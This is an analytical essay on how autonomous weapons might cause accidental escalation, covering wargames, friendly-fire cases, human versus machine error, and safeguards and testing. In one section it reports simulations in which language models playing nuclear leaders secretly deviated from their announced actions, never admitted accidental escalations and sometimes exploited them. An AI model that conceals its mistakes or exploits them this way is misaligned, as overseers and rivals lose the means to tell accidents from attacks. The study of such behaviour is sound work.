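With so few real cases, researchers have turned to wargames, in which people work through an invented crisis. RAND, an American research institute, ran one with AI and autonomous forces for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players could change how autonomous their systems were, and they used this to signal resolve. A player who gives weapons more freedom to fire makes a threat more convincing, but also gives up some control over whether to carry it out. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

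RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals between countries, especially those meant to calm a crisis. If a ship turned away to show restraint, software that processes only its range and weapons might miss the signal. The study was exploratory, and one game can show that an outcome is plausible but not how likely it is. The game is also better evidence about fast weapons than about faulty ones, since inadvertent escalation does not require a malfunction.

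*Avoiding accidental armageddon*, in Breaking Defense, describes a later game that CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution ran about a South China Sea crisis set six years in the future. The United States sent an aircraft carrier and its escorts to support the Philippines against China, and both powers deployed large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, ships and small submarines. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, designed the game to test possible safety rules for these craft. The experts who played it thought the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused. Their conclusion reflects concern about accidents, but the game did not measure how often an accident would lead to fighting.

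Lin-Greenberg's wargames provide a more direct comparison. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams heard that it was a Predator drone, and the other three heard that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died.

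None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. They suggested measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force. One officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. They still tried to limit the damage. One team chose a single missile launcher as its target, and another chose aircraft hangars to avoid casualties.

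Only seven teams took part, but all three that lost a crew recommended strikes and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending strikes would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

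Real events fit this pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board.

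These results are reassuring if an autonomous weapon mistakenly destroys another drone, but less so if it sinks a boat with people on board, because the side attacked would then be in the position of the three teams that recommended strikes. Lin-Greenberg tested how teams responded to the loss of a drone and did not include an attack by one. He also did not vary whether the shooting was an accident, so the games cannot show how much an apology would help.

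Drones might also make incidents more frequent, even if each one were less likely to escalate. UNIDIR (2023) warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem less risky. Another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggested that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation. He adds that repeated losses could eventually provoke a stronger response.

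The players in all these games knew that nobody would die. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that this can make people take more risks than they would in a real crisis. His players were also military planners, whereas in many countries elected politicians would make the final decision and might worry more about public opinion.

### What do language models do in simulated crises?

Other researchers have replaced the human players with language models. Their experiments mainly address the danger that AI advisers might push leaders towards escalation, or mislead them, as an AI-written report misled American officers about a Chinese ship in spring 2026. But one of the experiments also included accidents.

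The early studies used models that are now several generations old. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models run eight fictional countries, choosing from a fixed list of actions each turn. The models tended to escalate, sometimes in ways that were hard to predict. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario.

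Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran his own simulations with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models announced a planned action and then secretly chose an action, which could be different. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Payne added accidents to imitate miscommunication, technical failures and unauthorised acts. Whenever a player chose an action at or above the level of a nuclear threat, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more extreme. The simulation told the player responsible that this was an accident but showed the rival only the action.

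Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in total. The simulation prompted the players to consider telling their rivals that an escalation had been unintended, but none ever did. Some tried to exploit the accidents instead. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate aggression.

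Payne compares this to a well-known human error, in which people explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. The rivals' judgement was somewhat reasonable, though, because they had no wreckage to examine and received no explanation, and only about 7% of actions in the tournament were accidents. The players' silence about their accidents is more worrying, since only an admission could have distinguished an accident from an attack.

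Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused the other two. In one of those accidents, GPT-5.2 had chosen several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, and the simulation turned them into attacks on the enemy's capital and population centres. The accident defeated an attempt to limit a war that was already nuclear. Accidents could happen only after a player had begun making nuclear threats, so the experiment does not test whether an accident could start a conflict in peacetime.

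Time pressure seemed to make a large difference. All three all-out wars happened in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, players were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation. A player who believed this had a strong reason to attack.

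At least one player used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. These figures are far more extreme than the behaviour of real governments, none of which has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so they should not be read as a forecast.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes games between two AI-controlled nuclear powers with a border dispute. In the first version, the players avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without nuclear demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only in the third version, when the researchers told the same side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

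League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that the goals of a game may cause the escalation more than the models do. But they ran each version only a few times, and they acknowledge that their games also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They also found that models sometimes repeat history instead of responding to the game. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation.

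Running a model thousands of times would not remove a bias like this, because every copy has it. Language models are therefore doubtful substitutes for human leaders, though the experiments remain useful for learning how AI advisers might behave. Neither group of experiments included leaders responding to a fleet that was really malfunctioning. The wargames with people give a better idea of how a government might react, but Payne's simulations are more useful for studying what happens when only one side knows about the accident.

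### When would an accident be most dangerous?

A mistaken attack leads to war only if several further things happen, and a crisis can make all of them more likely at once. Suppose that in calm times an accident has a 30% chance of killing people. If people die, there is a 50% chance that the victim state thinks the attack was deliberate, then a 20% chance that it responds with force, and then a 10% chance that the exchange grows into a war. The overall risk of war is the product of these chances, 0.3%. If a crisis raises them to 80%, 80%, 60% and 30%, the risk is about 12%, or nearly 40 times as high. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how an accident that would probably cause only a diplomatic dispute in calm times could be disastrous during a crisis.

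An accidental attack is least likely to lead to war when a single weapon destroys an unoccupied machine, the two countries are on good terms and the weapon's owner quickly admits the mistake. The risk is also low when the victim has time to investigate and does not expect another attack. Most peacetime accidents would probably meet at least some of these conditions. During a war, an accidental strike might hardly stand out from the deliberate ones. The greater danger is that it hits a country that has stayed out of the war, as the missile that landed in Przewodów, Poland, did.

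An accidental attack is most likely to lead to war when many weapons kill people at the same time during a crisis, and when the target country already expects an attack and might lose its own weapons if it waits. If the attack continues after the government responsible has apologised, the apology will be hard to believe. A hotline might help the two governments talk, but it could not stop weapons that are not receiving commands.

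Mistakes near nuclear forces would be especially dangerous. A country with nuclear weapons relies on being able to retaliate after an attack. If a drone mistakenly destroyed one of its early-warning radars or missile submarines, its leaders might fear that an enemy was trying to take away that ability. They would then have a reason to use their remaining weapons before losing them, or at least to put them on higher alert.

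This reaction is not automatic. In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb deliberately attacked Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to think the raid was the start of a nuclear attack. A similar raid by American or Chinese drones, even an accidental one, would look much more threatening.

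Horowitz and colleagues worry that a government may take more risks if it doubts its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. It would have more reason to automate its warning systems or even its launch procedures. It might also put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or torpedoes, which hackers could take over or operators could lose control of. If a rival gained a large advantage from conventional autonomous weapons, the weaker side might rely more on its nuclear weapons.

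Submarines are a particular concern because countries could build autonomous craft to follow them, and crewed ships have already had a close call. In October 1962, American ships near Cuba dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire the torpedo, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

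An autonomous craft might follow a nuclear-armed submarine for weeks, far from anyone who could correct it. If the craft attacked by mistake, the submarine's government might learn only that the submarine had gone silent. The government would have to work out whether the submarine had suffered an accident, a drone had malfunctioned, or an enemy had begun hunting down its other nuclear-armed submarines.

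## Would weapons under human control do better?

Human control does not guarantee safety. People were in control on both sides of the 1962 submarine incident. A fair test of autonomous weapons therefore has to compare their mistakes with those people make in the same job. Several critics of Scharre's worry think machines would often do better.

### The case for machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known argument that robots could behave better in war than soldiers do. Soldiers get tired and frightened, and some take revenge for dead friends. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about one in ten soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians, and fewer than half agreed that troops should treat all civilians with dignity and respect. A robot would feel no anger, and because it would have no need to protect itself, it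 could hold its fire until the target was more certain. Arkin adds that people under stress fit new information into what they already expect, as the Vincennes crew did in 1988.

Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons tend to imagine a soldier who sees clearly and reasons calmly. Real soldiers in combat often do neither. Arkin does not claim that today's robots meet his standard, and he has supported a moratorium until they do.

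His point about self-protection is incomplete, though, because a drone feels no fear but its owners may still not want to lose it. In Altmann and Sauer's scenario of two swarms, each side programs its drones to fire early for that reason. An air-defence battery that holds fire until a threat is confirmed also puts the people it protects at risk.

Horowitz told Schneider that guided weapons, which already have a good deal of autonomy, are more accurate than older ones and generally make civilian casualties less likely. In the Second World War, an air force might have needed a couple of dozen aircraft and tens of thousands of pounds of bombs to destroy one compound. He also thinks militaries have strong reasons to make autonomous weapons reliable, because their own troops may die otherwise.

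This history is good evidence that machines help people hit the targets they have chosen, but much weaker evidence that machines choose targets well. The missiles at Minab went to the location planners had chosen, where there was a school.

The incentive to build reliable weapons also does more to fix common faults than rare ones. A commander soon finds out if a drone misses half its targets, but may never see a flaw that appears once in ten years. Even common faults can go unfixed. Air Force Times reported that the Gettysburg's identification equipment had been failing for weeks and that the carrier group had done almost nothing about it.

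In the introduction to the interview, Schneider describes the real risks as "less about killer drones and more about generals over-trusting their dashboards". The events of 2026 fit this view, as people relied on an outdated record before the Minab strike and on a false AI-assisted report when they prepared to board the Chinese ship. But decision-support systems are used much more widely than weapons that choose their own targets, so they have had more chances to cause trouble. The two dangers can also combine if a general believes a false report and it ends up in the target list of a whole fleet of drones.

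### Do military checks catch the errors?

Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, rated common fears about military AI as low in operational risk, meaning the risk of outcomes such as civilian casualties and fratricide. These fears were that AI would destroy the world, that autonomous weapons were unlawful, that nobody would be accountable for them, and that they could not tell soldiers from civilians. Lewis wrote the report for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy.

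His main reason was that no weapon acts alone. Before anyone fires, commanders have set the rules of engagement, planners have chosen the area and the weapons, and testers have looked for faults. An earlier CNA paper (2018) had likewise argued that human control of autonomous weapons works best when it covers the whole targeting process, not only the final decision to fire.

Lewis draws on the war in Afghanistan, where General Stanley McChrystal made protecting civilians a priority. Planners began placing snipers in key positions beforehand so that troops would rely less on artillery and bombs. Surveillance crews spent longer learning what normal life in a place looked like. Over time, the international force caused fewer civilian casualties. Lewis thinks a major reason was that soldiers had fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment, and he expects similar changes could make up for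 the weaknesses of an autonomous weapon.

The Afghan example supports Lewis's claim that good planning prevents mistakes, whether a person or a machine fires the weapon. Minab shows the limits of relying on planning, because the mistake there was made at the planning stage. Lewis also assumes that militaries buy weapons slowly and carefully. He reports that American weapons programmes took an average of 91 months to go from analysing requirements to having a system available. Russia's cheap Molniya drones probably did not go through a similar process.

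Lewis disagrees with Scharre less than his low rating suggests, because the rating does not cover accidents. He calls fratricide and mistaken attacks on civilians "serious and immediate risks". He points out that people in a military operation constantly correct small misunderstandings by talking to each other. A weapon that is out of contact loses those corrections, which he warns could lead to unintended acts and escalation between countries.

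### What happened over Kuwait?

At about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed a mistake by Kuwaiti air defences.

Early rumours pointed to a ground battery such as a Patriot, but by the next day people familiar with the case suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. An American official then told The Wall Street Journal that a single F/A-18 pilot launched three missiles at the American jets. A second official said this happened soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace (The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved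 in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) quotes both).

The pilot should have had several chances to notice the mistake. A former US Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the normal procedure is to send an IFF query and, if no friendly reply comes, to fly close enough to look. An aircraft that does not reply is still not a legitimate target unless it shows hostile intent. According to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026), unauthenticated video of the shooting suggests that the F/A-18 was close enough for its pilot to see the target.

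A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that ground controllers might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, so that the pilot saw what they had described, but thought even this was close to implausible. Another pilot wondered whether the shooting was deliberate, which TWZ found hard to believe.

Investigators were looking at whether the IFF worked, whether Kuwait knew the Americans' planned routes, and whether the two forces could talk to each other, according to the Czech-language report *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* from Aktuálně.cz. Neither government appears to have published the findings. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses without giving a cause. The claim that one pilot fired three missiles therefore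 still rests on a newspaper's account from unnamed officials.

If that account is right, a person controlled the weapon throughout and more than one aircraft was still hit. TWZ considers it highly improbable that anyone would make the same mistake three times at close range. That would be true if the mistakes were independent. If a pilot had a one in 100 chance of misidentifying any one jet, the chance of three independent mistakes in a row would be one in a million. But if the pilot decided at the start that the whole group was Iranian, that one belief could explain all three shots, and the chance would be closer to one in 100.

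Kuwaitis had reason to expect an attack, since the deadly drone strike on Port Shuaiba came the day before. Aktuálně.cz reports that local men ran up to one of the American pilots, fearing he was Iranian, and that he knelt and tried to convince them he was not.

New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* compares the shooting with the Patriot and Gettysburg cases. The comparison is fair on crowded skies and poor identification. But no official has said that AI played any part in Kuwait, so for now the case is better evidence about people than about machines.

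The same war may have produced another example. An American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and investigators are considering friendly fire, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter jet* (2026). They have not ruled out Iranian fire or a mechanical fault. In IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026), an unnamed American official said near misses of this kind are common there because pilots have to get close to incoming drones and missiles and it is "hard to tell what's what".

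### Do people make the same mistake together?

Scharre's argument depends on the assumption that human errors are more varied than machine errors. One pilot who fires three times does not refute that assumption, because Scharre is concerned about thousands of weapons making the same mistake. But people have also made the same mistake in large groups.

On the night of 11 July 1943, during the Allied invasion of Sicily, 144 American transport aircraft carried paratroopers over their own fleet and beaches. German aircraft had bombed the area that evening. Commanders had sent warnings that friendly aircraft were coming, but not every gun crew received them. According to the US Army's official history, the first aircraft passed safely. Then one machine gun opened fire, and within minutes gunners on the ships and the shore were shooting too. Twenty-three aircraft did not return and another 37 were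 badly damaged.

Human gunners chose those targets. They had all just been through the same raid, they could see little in the dark, and each crew that fired gave the next one a reason to think the aircraft were German. Sicily suggests that when people share an expectation and can see each other fire, a mass mistake is more likely than Scharre thinks.

Shared training can have a similar effect. The army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, so a different crew in the Tornado case might well have fired too. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing 26 people. The second pilot had also looked at the helicopters and did not object to the first pilot's identification. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on stubby wings, which made them look more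 like the Soviet-built type the pilots had in mind.

Orders can lead many people to make the same mistake, just as shared data can. A rule requiring every ship to treat unidentified aircraft as hostile affects a whole fleet on the day it goes out, much like a software update.

Still, people do not always act together on a false belief. The commander of the USS Sides judged the airliner near the Vincennes harmless. Air Force Times reports that during the Gettysburg shooting, the carrier group's lawyer was the first on its staff to notice a problem, spotting friendly markings on a track that others had labelled an anti-ship missile. The lawyer had a different job from the people firing, which may have made the mistake easier to see. A hundred copies of a program lack this kind of check unless their designers add one.

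Training can also help people disagree, since crews who know each other may find it easier to say that something looks wrong. In its statement on the Gettysburg, quoted by Janes, the navy cites too few chances to train together and a lack of cohesion across the carrier group.

Scharre's premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Human errors vary less than he suggests, especially under attack, but people still differ somewhat in information, temperament and timing, while identical software does not. Nobody seems to have measured how large this advantage is in combat. Machines have one advantage over people, since engineers can correct every copy of a program once they understand a fault. Armed forces have to teach the lessons of friendly fire to each new generation of crews, and do not always succeed.

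### Fewer mistakes, but a worse disaster

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes automation as a way to reduce human error, but one that can also introduce new kinds of mistakes. Both effects can occur in the same fleet.

Suppose the people controlling a fleet of drones make 20 wrong attacks a year, all in separate incidents. An autonomous version makes only five, but each year it also has a 1% chance of a shared failure that causes 500 wrong attacks in a day. That adds an average of five a year, which brings the autonomous fleet's average to ten, half the human figure.

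For a long time the autonomous fleet would look even better than that. It would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a shared failure, and during those years it would make a quarter as many mistakes as the human crews. Its owners would see no sign in their data of the risk of a shared failure.

If each wrong attack kills about the same number of people, the autonomous fleet causes half as many deaths as the human crews, but it could still be more likely to start a war. Suppose an isolated wrong attack has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a war. The human crews' 20 mistakes then carry a risk of about 0.2% a year, and the autonomous fleet's five isolated ones about 0.05%. The autonomous fleet is less likely to start a war unless a mass failure has more than a 15% chance of starting one. If that chance were 50%, the fleet's total risk would be about 0.55% a year, nearly three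 times that of the crews.

So Arkin could be right that machines would kill fewer civilians even if Scharre is right that they would make a catastrophe more likely. Lewis asks whether a machine would pose less risk to civilians than a human soldier, which is mainly a question about averages. He takes this standard from the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that society accepts medicines with side effects because they do more good than harm. A medicine with a hidden flaw could also harm everyone who takes it, but the harm usually appears over weeks or years, so regulators have time to withdraw the medicine. A malfunctioning swarm might do all its damage in minutes, before anyone could stop it.

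Defense One raised a similar problem in 2015 with a hypothetical in which self-driving cars cut road deaths by 90%, but a human driver could easily have prevented the remaining deaths. Most people would presumably still want the cars. Lewis adds that people forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's, so they might not trust a weapon that only matched human performance.

The average is probably the better guide for a gun that defends a ship far from other traffic, where even a bad malfunction could hit very little. The worst case should count for much more when hundreds of drones patrol near a rival's nuclear forces.

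### How strong is each step?

Scharre's case depends on several claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons will sometimes attack the wrong target | Air-defence accidents, and tests in which recognition software failed in new surroundings | Error rates for autonomous weapons in service |
| Identical weapons can all fail in the same way | The F-22s that lost their computers at the date line | A public case of an armed autonomous fleet failing like this |
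| People's mistakes are more varied | Crews that held their fire when others did not | A measured comparison, and Sicily is evidence against a strong version |
| Supervisors may step in too late | Research on Patriot crews, and the five-minute delay in the Gettysburg case | Trials with trained crews and large armed swarms |
| A rare mass failure could do more harm than many small mistakes | Wargames in which deaths led players to recommend strikes | Any real case, and an estimate of how often mass failures would happen |

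The third claim is the weakest, but the argument still holds with a weaker version of it. Even if human crews were just as likely to share a false belief, an autonomous fleet could act on it faster and with fewer chances for anyone to object. The last claim matters most for policy and has the least evidence. In the invented example, lowering the yearly chance of a mass failure from 1% to 0.01% would make the autonomous fleet clearly better on every measure, but testing could not distinguish a fleet with the higher rate from one with the lower rate in a reasonable time.

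The critics also lack evidence for part of their argument. There is plenty of evidence that people make terrible mistakes in war and that guided weapons hit what people aim them at. But Arkin's conclusion also requires machines to choose targets better than people do in the confusing conditions where people fail. Missile defence at sea may come close to that, but there is no public record of weapons doing it while searching for targets across a populated area.

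### Would more capable AI be less brittle?

Much of the case against machines is that they are brittle, meaning they work well in familiar conditions and fail badly outside them. Lewis gave the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that would have had to start from scratch if the size of the board had changed. He thought general AI, able to handle many kinds of problem, was distant, and cited one researcher's estimate that it was 50 to 250 years away. Horowitz (2016) wrote that robots able to tell a person holding a rifle from one holding a stick still seemed to be "on the horizon".

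That picture is out of date, because language models now direct robots around simulated warehouses, write intelligence reports and play national leaders in wargames. They are hardly narrow in Lewis's sense. Such a model could use context that older weapons did not. It might have matched the aircraft near the Vincennes to a delayed airliner, or checked whether the site in Minab was still a military base. Scharre's claim that a machine can only do what someone programmed it to do is weaker now than it was in 2016.

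Ramos thinks the limit is permanent, at least in ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and he argues that telling which takes a soldier's judgment, while software can only compare patterns. He may be right about current weapons, but his claim that more data and computing power will not solve the problem is a prediction. He also regards the sky as an easier place for autonomous weapons because it is uncluttered and predictable. That is too confident, because the errors involving the Tornado, the airliners and the F-15Es all happened in the air.

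Autonomous weapons mostly do not use large language models yet. In March 2026 Horowitz told Schneider that these models are not suitable for running such weapons and that the Pentagon was not using them for this. The kind of weapon he described as feasible uses an image classifier trained on a specific target, such as Russian tanks. It flies to an area and checks one image after another until it finds a match. A small drone may also lack the computing power to run a much larger model, and one that relied on a distant data centre would need a link that an enemy could jam.

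A weapon that weighed context would bring new problems. Lewis warned that militaries designed their tests for systems that follow fixed rules, and that an AI system might change after testing. The language models in earlier crisis simulations reacted strongly to how researchers described the scenario, so a model that passed a thousand tests might still behave differently if an operator reworded an order. Its mistakes could also be harder to spot, because it could give a plausible reason for them.

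Better judgement would not remove the problem of identical copies either. If several countries' weapons relied on the same few models, a mistaken assumption in one model could affect more of the world's arsenals than any flaw in a single missile's software.

Commanders would also give a more capable weapon more to do. If its error rate fell by a factor of ten but it made 20 times as many decisions, it would attack the wrong target twice as often.

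## What would limit a cascade, and is it in place?

Autonomous weapons will still make some mistakes however much their judgement improves, but designers can try to limit the effects. They can try to keep bad data from causing a wrong attack, one wrong attack from becoming twenty, and one flaw from affecting a whole fleet. Every safeguard has some disadvantage in combat, so militaries rarely want all of them.

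| Safeguard | What it limits | Military cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area and time limits | How far a faulty weapon can roam | Targets escape by leaving the area | Spoofed navigation shifts the boundary |
| Target limits | The kinds of object at risk | The weapon ignores unfamiliar threats | The software mistakes a bus for a permitted target |
| Ammunition limits | The number of wrong attacks | The weapon may run out during a real raid | Many weapons each use up a small allowance |
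| Holding fire when data conflict or the link fails | Attacks based on doubtful data | An enemy can disable the weapon by jamming it | All the data agree and are wrong |
| Independent sensors | False confirmation | Extra weight and cost, and more missed targets | The sensors share a map or data feed |
| Varied software | Failure of the whole fleet | More development, training and maintenance | The programs contain the same mistake |
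| Stop command | Attacks after someone notices the error | The weapon needs a radio link | The command arrives late or not at all |

### Limits on where, when and how often

Limits on area, time and ammunition reduce what Scharre calls damage potential, even if neither people nor the software have detected a mistake.

Limiting where or how long an autonomous drone flies can greatly reduce the area in which it might attack by mistake. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for two hours can reach any point within 200 kilometres, an area of about 126,000 square kilometres. Confining it to a square 10 kilometres on each side reduces that to 100 square kilometres. If the objects it might mistake for targets are evenly spread, this removes more than 99.9% of them. Cutting the flight to 30 minutes instead would reduce the original area to a sixteenth.

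A geographic boundary works only if the drone knows its own position, because an enemy who shifts its satellite navigation by ten kilometres also moves the boundary. A time limit is a useful backup, since a clock or a small fuel tank is harder to interfere with. A boundary also lets a convoy escape by driving across it.

Target limits work best when few harmless objects resemble the target. A weapon that attacks only one type of radar signal is less likely to mistake something harmless for a target than one that looks for "vehicles". The British inquiry into the Tornado shooting called for narrower criteria for the same reason.

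Ammunition limits have to account for the whole fleet. Fifty drones with four missiles each could make 200 wrong attacks. If each drone needs fresh permission after its first attack, the maximum falls to 50, which could still be a disaster. A commander could also send five drones and check what they hit before sending the other 45. A flaw that shows up immediately would then cause at most five wrong attacks, but the enemy would have time to prepare for the remaining drones.

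Software companies use the same method when they send an update to a few customers first. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update without doing this, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike then began releasing such updates in stages. Militaries could also release targeting software in stages, although in Ukraine a drone unit may need a new version within days to get past new jamming.

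### When should a weapon hold its fire?

In engineering, a machine's safe state is the condition it falls back on when something goes wrong. For an attack drone, this usually means not attacking. A one-way drone still has to come down somewhere, so its designers also need to choose where it will crash or whether it will destroy itself in the air.

Requiring sensors to agree makes a weapon miss more real targets. Suppose a sensor recognises 90% of real targets and wrongly flags 1% of harmless objects. If a drone fires only when two such independent sensors agree, it wrongly flags one harmless object in 10,000 but recognises only 81% of real targets. That miss rate may be acceptable for a drone hunting trucks, but a ship using the same rule against ten missiles would on average miss nearly two instead of one, and each missed missile could kill dozens of sailors.

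An enemy can also exploit the safe state, because a cheap jammer will stop any drone that abandons its attack when it loses contact. Horowitz told Schneider that the ability to finish an attack without a link becomes an "absolute necessity" where jamming is heavy. Scharre's fail-safe option is a reasonable compromise, because the drone can still finish an attack that a person has already approved.

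### Do separate sensors and programs fail separately?

Sensors that share a data feed can repeat the same error, so designers have to trace each reading back to its source. A drone with both a camera and a radar can still be wrong if it places their readings on the same wrong map. A second sensor may also be too heavy or expensive for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

Using different software on different drones makes it less likely that a whole fleet fails at once, but more likely that part of it does. Suppose any program has a 1% chance each year of a flaw that makes every drone using it fail. A fleet with one program has a 1% chance of failing completely. If half the fleet uses a second, independent program, the chance that everything fails in the same year drops to 0.01%, but the chance that half the fleet fails rises to about 2%. The average number of drones that fail each year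 stays the same, so the second program is worthwhile if losing control of the whole fleet would be much more than twice as bad as losing control of half.

In practice, the failures of separately written programs are not fully independent. In a well-known test that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Most versions were very reliable, but two or more failed together in over a thousand of the million test cases, far more often than chance would explain. The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

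Modern image-recognition programs may have even more in common, since developers often start from the same public models and images. Using a variety of programs is still worthwhile, because even partly different programs may not share every flaw.

### What can a stop command do?

A stop command is the most obvious safeguard, but it needs a working link and someone who has noticed the problem. Designers can improve on it by making the weapon hold its fire unless it receives a command to continue, perhaps every 30 seconds. Trains that brake when the driver lets go of a handle use the same principle. Jamming the link then stops the weapon from firing instead of leaving it out of control, though the enemy may jam the link for that purpose.

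The command also has to be secure, because a hacker who could send it might disarm a whole fleet. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. This protects soldiers from losing a system because its supplier changes its mind. But a manufacturer that discovered a dangerous flaw could not stop the weapons itself and would have to persuade the military to do so.

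The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". Taken literally, this requirement is hard to reconcile with a drone that has no communications link after launch.

### How much can testing prove?

To be 95% confident that a weapon fails less than once in a million trials, testers need about 3 million trials without a failure. A weapon that fails once in a million trials has a 0.999999^*n* chance of getting through *n* trials without failing, and that chance drops to 5% at about 3 million. If one failure occurs, testers need about 4.7 million trials in total. At one realistic trial a minute, day and night, 3 million trials would take nearly six years.

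A software update may make earlier trial results out of date. The trials also have to resemble the conditions of war and be independent.

Testing is weakest for failures that affect a whole fleet. To show with the same confidence that such a failure happens less than once a century, a military would have to operate the fleet for about 300 years without one. No military can wait that long, so militaries have to rely on analyzing how the fleet might fail and on limiting the damage if that analysis is wrong.

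Simulation can supply millions of trials cheaply, but an enemy will look for conditions the trials left out. Suppose one paint pattern in ten million makes a drone mistake a truck for a missile launcher. Random testing would probably miss it, but an enemy who found it could paint it on a thousand worthless trucks. The failure rate measured in testing would then no longer be a good guide to how often the drone makes this mistake in combat.

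Some faults are also easy to overlook. UNIDIR points out that a system may fail and still function, but very differently. A test of whether a drone flies and hits its target could miss a fault in how it selects targets.

Testers can hire people to attack a system as an enemy would. They can also use mathematical proof to verify small, simple parts of the software. In a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, engineers used proof to help secure the software of an uncrewed helicopter, and hackers with access to part of its computer could not take over the flight controls. Software verified in a similar way could block any shot outside an approved area, but it would need an accurate position and would not distinguish a tank from a bus inside that area.

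### What do American rules require?

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), includes several of these safeguards. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Operators must have clear controls for switching functions on and off. Developers must test weapons against realistic countermeasures, look for unexpected behaviour, and check after each update that important safety features have not been weakened.

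Most new autonomous weapons that use lethal force also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. At the second review, the officials must confirm that someone is monitoring for changes in data or surroundings that could cause failures, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

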